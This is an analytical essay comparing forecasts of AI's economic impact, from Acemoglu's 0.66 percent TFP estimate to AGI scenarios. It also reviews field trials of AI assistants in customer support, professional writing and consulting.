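# Forecasting AI's effects on work: current language models and artificial general intelligence

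## Language models, general intelligence and the measures of economic effect

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to yearly economic growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to about 30. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen, published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is 0.07 points a year over ten years, from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The highest is 30, from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, and the next highest is 18, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The other eleven, mostly from banks, international bodies and university economists, are between 0.1 and 3.

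Acemoglu estimates that AI would leave the economy 0.7 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would double in under three years. The 30 percent figure needs qualifying, because it is the growth rate of the whole world economy in 2035 and includes about 3 points of ordinary growth. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not personally predict that US growth will average 30 percent over the next decade. Without that figure, the top of the range is still 18 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. The gap is about 250-fold when both are annual rates.

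The forecasts are further apart than is usual among economists who have read the same studies, largely because the forecasters mean different things by "AI". Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts assume AI will get no better than it was when the forecaster wrote. In Korinek and Suh's analysis, as in GATE, AI improves until it can do everything people do for a living. The low forecasts are usually described as being about language models and the high ones as being about artificial general intelligence, though this is a bit misleading.

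### What a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") arranged in layers, that a developer has trained to predict text. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. At each point it predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gives the actual continuation a higher probability. To predict how contracts continue, the network has to learn the patterns they follow, and drafting a new contract requires the same patterns. Nobody programs in rules about contracts or software.

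In a second stage of training, developers make the network useful by rewarding it for answers that people prefer and, in fields like mathematics and coding, for answers that a program can check (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). They then build a product around it. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a system whose software gives a model memory, a browser and a computer to operate, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

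OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, at first to software developers, and it could write passable paragraphs on request. GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as programmers type, came out as a preview in 2021 and went on general sale in 2022. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND.

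Agents became ordinary working tools in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate based on a looser standard, that one model from late 2025 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half of the time. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The date of a forecast therefore matters, because an economist who measured "AI" in early 2024 was mostly measuring chatbots.

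### What "AGI" means

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) predates all of these products. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for machines that could serve in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since, and those that matter for economic forecasts fall into three groups: economic, cognitive and modelling.

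OpenAI's 2018 charter has the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is less measurable than it sounds. *parrotrobot's shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, points out that more than half of England's people once worked in agriculture. Machines took over most of that work, yet nobody would credit farm machinery with half of today's economic value, because people moved on to other work. "Most work" could therefore mean most of the work people do today, or most of the work that is still valuable after the economy has adjusted. On the first reading, people might still be busy with new occupations after AGI arrives, while on the second, wages would make up much less than half of national income. The charter doesn't specify which meaning applies, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's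 mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity but doesn't define AGI.

The cognitive definitions start from the human mind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave one in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*: "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". Hassabis meant *all*, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or to found a new genre of art, and added the physical skill of athletes on top. (Kantrowitz had asked about Sam Altman's wish that everyone would agree AGI had already gone by. Hassabis's answer was "absolutely not".)

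Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind when they did the work, propose a less demanding standard. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They expect that a system above the median on all ten would do well in many real settings. Most of the labour market lies somewhere between the median adult and Einstein, so an economic forecast depends heavily on which of the two the forecaster has in mind.

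Economists who model AGI want a definition they can write as an assumption. Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability of AI to perform all tasks that humans can perform. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) says AGI exists once every kind of valuable work could be done with some finite amount of computation. This includes physical work, on the premise that computers can control machines. Restrepo states explicitly that the definition concerns what is feasible. AGI would therefore exist even if replacing a therapist took a city's worth of electricity and therapists kept their jobs as a result.

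Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that some work can't be replicated at any price, such as sport, which people watch because humans are doing it. They propose a looser definition, under which AI needs to handle only a set of tasks large enough for output to grow without limit, and humans can still do work such as sport. This seems right, and it changes Restrepo's argument very little.

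None of these definitions specifies how the system works. Burnell and colleagues say they care about what a system can accomplish and take no position on the mechanism. "LLM" refers to a method, so a system built on language models could also turn out to be AGI. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Hassabis is sure that large models of this type will be a key component of AGI, but suspects that one or two further breakthroughs are needed, such as learning continuously after training. He rejects the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that such models are a dead end.

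The economically important distinction is between current tools and a system that can stand in for a worker. If an AI assistant helps a clerk write letters faster, the office still needs the clerk. If a manager can hand the clerk's whole job to a system, including noticing and fixing problems, the office has to decide whether to keep the clerk.

### The economic measures, in one office

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and choose how finely to divide it. O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, lists "teach theories of economics" as one task. Korinek and Suh divide it into smaller tasks, such as planning a lecture, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. AI might do some of these long before others.

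A hypothetical office employs ten people at $65,000 each, for a payroll of $650,000. It pays another $350,000 to the owners of its building and equipment, and its output is worth the total, $1 million. Answering routine letters accounts for a tenth of the payroll, or one person's working year. A language model then halves that time.

*Exposure* is the share of work that AI could speed up or do, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. In this office, it is at least a tenth. Published exposure figures depend heavily on the forecaster's threshold for counting a job as exposed. According to Cunningham's summaries, Goldman Sachs estimates that about two-thirds of jobs are exposed to some degree, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which counts a job only if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, puts the share at 42 percent.

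*Diffusion* is how widely people use a technology. It too has several measures, and they can be far apart. A forecast for the euro area notes that 75 percent of large firms use AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees use it regularly.

It is *augmentation* if the clerk drafts each letter with the model's help and checks it, and *automation* if the model answers half of the letters with nobody involved. The hours saved are the same, so the productivity sums below give the same result for both. Real cases are often mixed. Language models did most of the drafting of Sarma and colleagues' own report, so that task was largely automated, but the researchers' job was augmented because they still set the report's direction, checked the facts and fixed made-up citations.

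*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. The office now does the same work with 9.5 working years of labour instead of 10, so its labour productivity is up by 5.3 percent. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together. Saving half a working year of labour cuts the total bill by $32,500, from $1 million to $967,500, so TFP is up by about 3.4 percent. TFP rises less than labour productivity because the building and the equipment have not become more productive.

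It is easy to confuse total factor productivity (TFP) with labour productivity when comparing forecasts. The OECD forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP. Expressed as labour productivity, the same forecast is 0.4 to 0.9 points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to estimate long-run gains in labour productivity.

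The *labour share* is the fraction of income that goes to workers, 65 percent in this example. If the office cuts half a post and charges its customers the same, the share falls to just under 62 percent and the owners keep the difference. The share will be different if the office lowers its prices or gives the clerk other work, so a productivity figure alone doesn't show who gets the money.

To go from one office to an economy, forecasters mostly rely on *Hulten's theorem*. To a first approximation, it gives the economy's productivity gain as the sum of the savings on individual tasks, each weighted by the task's share of total spending:

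$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \sum_i (\text{share of spending on task } i) \times (\text{fraction of its cost saved})$$

The letters account for 6.5 percent of the office's costs (a tenth of the 65 percent spent on wages). The model saves half of that, or 3.25 percent, if the software is free. If the software costs $10,000 a year, the gain drops to 2.25 percent.

*AI Economics* (2026), an online explainer, breaks the calculation into four numbers that forecasters have to supply: the share of wages that goes on tasks AI can do, the proportion of those tasks where using it is profitable, the labour share, and the fraction of time saved. If every workplace in the country were like this office, and the model were worth using in a quarter of them over the next ten years, the gain would be 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.8 percent. That is 0.08 points per year, close to the bottom of Cunningham's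 list. The gain is small, even though the tool halves the time of a common task, because it is the product of four fractions.

The theorem is reliable for small changes because it uses each task's share of spending from before the change. Even if the letters became free, the office could save at most the 6.5 percent it spends on them. But if AI made most tasks nearly free, spending would move towards whatever was still slow or expensive, and the old shares would give a poor estimate. The theorem also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out other effects, such as new products or faster invention.

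### Three questions for a forecaster

Anyone who forecasts AI's economic effect must make assumptions, stated or not, about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how the economy will respond. Sarma and colleagues similarly divide the question into capability, deployment and transformation. They observe that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

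Many of the low forecasts assume that AI will be able to do only what it does already. This is defensible when estimating the value of existing tools, but in a forecast for the 2030s it is a strong claim about technology, which economists often make without arguing for it.

How widely people will use AI depends partly on cost. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision study that found that, for tasks machines could already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. Law and habit also matter. A hospital that wants software to read its scans has to deal with device regulators, malpractice liability and insurers' billing codes, however good the software is. Factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. ChatGPT's first two months show that software can spread almost at once, but trying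 a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a hospital. AI Frontiers attributes the difference between Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points a year and the OECD's estimate to the question of how widely people will use AI. In terms of labour productivity, those estimates differ less than fourfold, compared with a 250-fold gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's.

The economy's response covers everything that happens after the office has saved its half-year of labour. The clerk might move to other work that AI speeds up, or to nursing or teaching, where it has so far helped less. If enough people move to the slower sectors, those sectors become a larger part of the economy and hold down average productivity growth. Invention could offset this. A tool that makes existing work cheaper raises output once, and growth then drifts back to its old rate. But if AI could also do the research that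 leads to new tools, growth might keep rising, because people could add researchers by building more computers.

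## Acemoglu's estimate of what language models add to productivity

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest on Cunningham's list and also the easiest to check, because it is four numbers multiplied together. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel memorial prize in 2024, circulated the paper as a draft in April of that year and later published a revised version in the journal *Economic Policy*. For the United States over ten years, the published calculation is:

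$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

AI could do about a fifth of the country's work, measured by wages, and using it would be profitable for 23 percent of that fifth. AI therefore affects 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those tasks it cuts labour costs by 27 percent, and since labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the work, total costs fall by 14.4 percent. A saving of 14.4 percent on 4.6 percent of the economy raises TFP by 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.064 points a year. For comparison, US productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

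Many summaries, including Cunningham's, still give the draft's total of 0.71 percent instead of the published 0.66 percent, which Acemoglu regards as an upper bound. The difference seems to come from the labour share, because the same calculation with 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent gives 0.71. The published version uses the labour share of the industries where the exposed tasks are, and those industries pay slightly less of their income to workers than the average. The assumptions about AI are the same in both versions.

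### Where the four numbers come from

The 20 percent comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who had GPT-4 rate all 19,265 tasks in the O*NET catalogue and 2,087 broader work activities. People also rated the broader activities to check GPT-4's ratings. One rating covered what a language model could do alone at the time. Another allowed for software that developers might build on top of it, including image recognition. A looser rating covered what such systems might ultimately do, but Acemoglu set it aside as too speculative for the near future.

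Acemoglu used a detailed version of the rating that allows for added software, in which GPT-4 estimated how much of each task AI could do, in steps of 25 percent. He counted a task as exposed only if the estimate was above half. This cut-off is quite strict, since a task that AI could half do contributes nothing. It left 4,089 tasks. After he grouped these into occupations and weighted the occupations by pay, they made up 20 percent of the national wage bill. The figure takes some account of progress after 2023, because it allows for software that nobody had built yet. But it relies on a 2023 model's guess about later models, and it does not rise during the ten years.

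The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and co-authors. They estimated that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the visual tasks AI could do. Acemoglu applies this percentage to every exposed task, including writing and clerical work. He acknowledges that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI.

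This is probably the weakest of the four inputs. A factory may need a vision system built for its own production line, whereas one language model can handle many kinds of letters and reports, so the cost per task could be much lower. The baseline also leaves out further falls in the price of computing. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10 percent a year, the profitable share would be about 30 percent and the ten-year gain about 0.9 percent. Acemoglu considers that rate aggressive, because firms also have to pay for programming and data, which don't get cheaper when chips do.

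The 27 percent is the average speed-up from two early trials, one of ChatGPT-3.5 for office writing (40 percent) and one of an assistant for customer-support staff (14 percent). Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished about 56 percent faster, because the task was unusually well suited to the tool. Including it would raise the average to 36 percent and the total gain to 0.89 percent. With this input, the estimate most clearly holds capability fixed, because it applies results from the first generation of tools to a whole decade.

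The labour share and the share of tasks exposed to AI together limit the gain this calculation can produce. If AI did every exposed task in every workplace at no cost, the gain would be 20 percent of 53.5 percent, or 10.7 percent over ten years, which is about one point a year. Better models can raise the savings on the tasks already counted, but the total can't pass that limit unless they can also do more tasks. With AGI as Korinek and Suh define it, the exposed share would rise from 20 percent to 100 percent.

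### The lower figure for hard tasks

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, meaning that success is easy to observe and a straightforward rule leads to it. Transcribing and bookkeeping are easy in this sense, while diagnosing, hiring and caring are hard. When a task has no clear measure of success, AI has to learn by copying people who do it, and he doesn't expect it to do much better than their average.

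A research assistant labelled 500 of the exposed tasks by hand, and a statistical model extended the labels to the rest, based on the wording of their descriptions. The model estimated a 98 percent chance that maintaining equipment service records is easy, and about a 10 percent chance that interviewing credit card applicants is. Some results are odd, such as the rating of writing reports or academic papers on climate research as probably easy, which Acemoglu thinks understates the difficulty.

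About 73 percent of the exposed work turned out to be easy. For the hard remainder he had no evidence on savings, so he assumed 7 percent, half of the customer-support result. Multiplying both savings by the labour share gives:

$$0.0334 \times 0.1445 + 0.0126 \times 0.0375 \approx 0.0053$$

This is the source of the 0.53 percent that people often quote, which Acemoglu considers the more reasonable estimate.

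AI Frontiers presents the split between easy and hard tasks as the main disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to gradually handle harder tasks. But the split makes little difference to Acemoglu's estimate. The total would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on the hard tasks, and 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on the easy ones. The estimate is low mostly because it excludes the other 80 percent of work, which GPT-4 didn't rate as exposed. Korinek's continuous scale matters far more for that work, since more of it would become exposed if AI kept getting better at harder tasks.

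### Output and wages

The gain in GDP is larger than the gain in TFP, because firms in a more productive economy invest more. If the stock of buildings and equipment grows in proportion to TFP, GDP is 1.16 percent higher after ten years, or 0.93 percent with the allowance for hard tasks. If investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation, the figures are 1.56 and 1.4 percent. Acemoglu still treats TFP as the better guide to how much people benefit, because they have to consume less to fund the extra investment.

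In the version of Acemoglu's estimate where GDP rises by 1.4 percent, average wages rise by about 0.8 percent. Owners of capital receive more of the gain, and their share of national income rises by about 0.3 percentage points. The effects are fairly even across groups of workers, because tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly through the workforce than the tasks that robots and older software took over. The main exception is women with little education, whose real wages he expects to fall slightly.

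These wage results are less reliable than the productivity figure. They count all of the exposure as automation, with no allowance for AI that helps people do their own jobs better. They also depend on the assumption that displaced workers will compete for other work much as they did between 1980 and 2016.

### The same method with larger inputs

In June 2024, two months after the draft, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got an estimate about ten times as high. They chose a higher value for every input, based on their own reading of the research. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives both sets of inputs side by side. The table shows how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent changes when each input is changed alone, and then when the changes are added one by one from top to bottom.

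| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain, this change alone | Ten-year TFP gain, changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Exposed work where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The final 6.8 percent is 0.68 percentage points a year. No single input changes more than threefold, but the changes multiply to produce a tenfold gap. AI hadn't improved much in the two months between the papers, and neither paper assumes AGI, so the gap comes from how economists read the evidence on existing tools. This is good evidence that forecasters can disagree widely without disagreeing about AGI, although the disagreement is much smaller than the gap to Korinek and Suh's 18 percent a year.

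Aghion and Bunel also tried a method based on history. If AI has the same effect as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. If its effect is like that of digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add 0.8 points. This method doesn't require estimates of exposure or savings, but it assumes that AI will be as important as electricity or computers, which is most of what a forecaster needs to find out.

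In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that generative AI would make TFP and GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than they would otherwise be. The group kept the 23 percent from the computer vision study but counted 40 percent of the economy as exposed. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's result from 0.66 to 1.3 percent, which is most of the difference between the two estimates.

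Penn Wharton's economists also assume that the saving on each task grows, from about 25 percent at the start to 40 percent over several decades. Theirs is one of the few low forecasts in which AI gets better at the work, though slowly. AI's contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Growth returns almost to its old rate once adoption levels off, and the total gain reaches only 3.7 percent by 2075.

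In 2024 the OECD forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which is more than Acemoglu estimated. Very little of the difference comes from larger savings. The OECD assumed a saving of 30 percent, which would raise Acemoglu's result only to 0.74 percent over the whole decade. The rest comes from how much work the OECD counted as exposed to AI, how widely it expected firms to use AI, and how industries affect one another. A cheaper accountant, for example, lowers costs for the builder who hires one. The forecast also allows for the drag on growth as sectors with slower productivity growth expand.

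The same economists have since raised the top of their range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate gains for 65 US industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. They expect the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest where the work is mostly manual.

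Goldman Sachs published the oldest of these forecasts, 1.5 points a year, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Cunningham's summary, the bank's economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, treated 13 of O*NET's 39 types of work activity as exposed to AI. They assumed AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. They left out robots, so they also excluded outdoor and physical jobs.

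They assumed AI would replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job's tasks, and help the worker if it could do between 10 and 49 percent. On these assumptions, AI replaces 7 percent of US workers, helps 63 percent and doesn't affect the rest. These are assumptions about a fairly limited tool, and even the most optimistic of the four alternatives is still far from a forecast of AGI.

Goldman's number differs from Acemoglu's in two other ways. It measures labour productivity, and Acemoglu's nearest equivalent is the GDP gain of roughly 0.1 points a year. It also covers the ten years after most businesses have adopted AI. Briggs and Kodnani note that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the technical breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Their 1.5 points might therefore apply to the 2030s or even the 2040s, while Acemoglu's ten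 years began in 2024, so both forecasts could in principle be right.

### Holding AI fixed for ten years

In 2026, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, who work for a commodity-trading firm, criticized these models more generally. They argue that economists fixate on what AI can do now and neglect how fast it spreads and how much of a job it can eventually reach. This criticism only partly applies to Acemoglu. He does hold exposure and savings fixed for ten years, but his 23 percent input concerns only whether firms will find AI worth using, and slow adoption is one of his main reasons for thinking his productivity estimate is too high.

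Their own model starts from "workflow completeness", the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete from start to finish. They combine it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If people must still do a fifth of a job, for instance, AI can make the job at most five times as fast. They estimate that AI could eventually automate about 12 percent of construction, 68 percent of information, technology and finance, and 75 percent of customer service. They use this to forecast $1.5 trillion of additional US output within five years, $2 trillion in the longer run, and the loss of about 20 million jobs.

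The odd thing is that Verschuere and Cameron fix capability too, just at a higher level. They state that their ceilings do not rise as models improve, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or dependent on relationships. Someone who expects AGI would reject exactly that assumption, at least for the physical work, which Restrepo's definition of AGI includes. Their model is an improvement in that it separates giving workers a tool from reorganising the work around it. It can't show what would happen if AI's limits moved. (Their employer's own account may also hold investments in AI companies, as they disclose.)

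*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) addresses the problem of fixed capability more directly, by letting the savings input grow. The researchers tested models of different ability on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. They project that the time needed for a task will fall by 8 percent a year, and put the average effect on productivity at 175 percent. Multiplying this by 19.9 percent for exposure and 57 percent for the labour share gives a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

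That result is much too high for the formula they use. They leave out the share of tasks where AI is profitable, so they in effect assume it is profitable everywhere. They also multiply by the gain in productivity instead of the fraction of cost saved. Someone who is 175 percent more productive finishes the work in 36 percent of the time, saving 64 percent. Using 64 percent lowers the total to about 7 percent, and including the 23 percent of tasks where AI is profitable lowers it to 1.7 percent.

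So with faster work alone, a much better set of models raises the estimate from 0.7 to 1.7 percent. I don't expect the other inputs to stay put, though,

 because a tool that saves 64 percent of the time is worth buying for many tasks where one that saves 27 percent isn't. Better models should also be able to do tasks that GPT-4 rated as out of reach. With the inputs that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, chose for 2030, the same arithmetic gives anything from 0.7 to 14 percent over six years.

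Acemoglu defends his estimate by arguing that ten years is a short time for an economy to change. Firms have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, and he cites an estimate that digital technologies produce little gain for at least the first 20 years. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small and medium-sized firms do many of the tasks exposed to AI. He leaves out AI's effect on scientific research because he doesn't expect it to produce large advances within the decade. He also leaves out new products and kinds of work, partly because he thinks the industry is more interested in automation and advertising.

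These are good reasons to expect slow adoption, but they don't justify holding the technology fixed for that long. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who adapted Acemoglu's framework for Europe used a five-year horizon because the framework doesn't capture longer-term transformation. The shorter horizon seems better, since less than three years after the draft, agents were doing software work that none of the trials behind the 27 percent figure had tested.

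Acemoglu has nevertheless kept to his estimate. In April 2026, he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Two months later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu forecast a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks.

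He repeated the point in an essay that July, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) translated as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He expects that in ten years AI will be able to replace less than 5 percent of work. To show how slowly a technology can bring benefits, he cites the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. It was 95 percent accurate in 1997 but did almost nothing for consumers over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems.

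Acemoglu accepts that the technology has improved. MIT News quotes him describing "an acceleration" at the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026, with agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. His forecast is still about 5 percent of tasks, even though the ten years now run to 2036 instead of 2034. An unchanged forecast is consistent with the improvement only if the improvement makes little difference to what firms can profitably automate, and he hasn't published a new calculation to show that.

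Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which makes AGI "really relevant for these productivity projections". He doubts that AGI is close, because current models do badly at too much of what real jobs involve, such as judging how a group of people is reacting or connecting ideas from different fields. His disagreement with Korinek is largely about whether such a system will arrive within the decade, and his 0.66 percent estimate does not cover the case in which it does.

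## Trials of AI assistants in customer support, writing and consulting

Acemoglu's 27 percent figure is based on two trials, one in customer support and one in office writing, of models that are now several generations old. Both trials, like most since, compared workers who had a language model with workers who didn't, so a person did the job in both groups.

### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 people who answer technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Most of them work in the Philippines, and their customers are American small businesses. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, most of which is spent diagnosing the problem.

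The assistant was a version of GPT-3 that its developer had trained further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best performers. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget limited the number of places, so members of the same team got access at different times. This staggered rollout let the researchers compare the change in each worker's results with the change over the same months among colleagues who didn't have the tool. The design is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who went first. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its control group and had to use other staff for comparison.

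Staff with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. (Acemoglu used 14 percent, from an earlier draft.) Their chats became 8.5 percent shorter, and they handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved hardly changed.

Less skilled and less experienced staff improved far more than average, resolving about 30 percent more issues per hour. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled workers sped up only a little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

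This is probably because the model had learned from the top performers and its suggestions spread their habits to everyone else. Novices started to write more like their best colleagues. People who had used the tool still worked faster during software outages than they had before they got it, so some of the improvement lasted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out a long-run problem. The best workers followed the suggestions more and more, even though this made their work slightly worse, and that leaves fewer original solutions for training the next version.

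Gains in customer support aren't always this large. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a fully randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with 5,940 support workers in their first year. About half of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models for four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

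One reason for the small effect is that staff used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18 percent of staff never used one. The other is that the tool helped mainly at the start of a chat, with identifying the problem and proposing a solution. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes. The researchers estimate that using the tool in every chat would shorten that step by 28 percent but the whole chat by only 4 percent. Staff spend much of the remaining time waiting for the customer to reply or getting a seller's approval for a refund.

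When the best-rated fifth of Alibaba's staff used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers had to come back. Staff there handle several chats at once, and these top performers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Alibaba still gave it to everyone the day after the trial ended.

If Acemoglu had included Alibaba's 1.1 percent in his average, his estimate of labour saved would have been about 18 percent instead of 27, and his estimate of the ten-year productivity gain would have been 0.45 percent instead of 0.66.

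### Writing and consulting in 2023

Noy and Zhang ran the writing trial, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and paid them to write documents such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Everyone did the first task without AI. For the second, a randomly chosen half had access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

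The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes, or 40 percent, less. Grades rose by 18 percent. As in customer support, the weakest workers improved most, while people who had already written well mainly saved time.

A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited spent about three minutes on it and made mostly superficial changes, and longer editing didn't lead to better grades. The graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and on these tasks participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the early 2023 model did alone.

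The tasks suited the model unusually well because each fitted into a short prompt, called for fairly generic writing and needed no knowledge of a particular company. Nobody checked the facts, partly because that would have used up the grading budget. For these reasons, Noy and Zhang expect smaller direct gains in the real economy. In a follow-up two weeks later, participants who used ChatGPT in their own jobs rated it less useful than participants had during the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no help in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers.

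Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group on two kinds of task, one that suited the model and one that didn't. In the first, consultants worked through 18 questions about developing a new shoe for a neglected market. Those with GPT-4 completed more of them, reached the last one 23 to 28 percent sooner and gave answers that graders rated about a third better.

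In the other task, consultants had to choose which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers supplied a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. They designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted everything in. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and so did 60 percent of those who had also received a short introduction to using it.

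Consultants with GPT-4 also finished this task faster, and graders who didn't know the correct answer found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have thought the tool was a success. But the researchers built the task around a weakness of GPT-4, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, and newer models may not share the weakness.

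### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Each of these trials tested one tool, which makes it hard to tell how much a better model would help. Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* tested this directly. It recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly online, and randomly assigned them either no AI or one of 13 models. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more raised the pay from $15 to $30.

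Merali reports that tasks took about 8 percent less time for each year of progress in the models, and 6.3 percent less for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The evidence for both is weaker than the word "laws" suggests. The compute result is not statistically significant. If compute made no difference, an effect at least that large would still turn up by chance about three times in ten. The yearly result is significant, but the calculation treats people with no AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the trend mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having any model at all.

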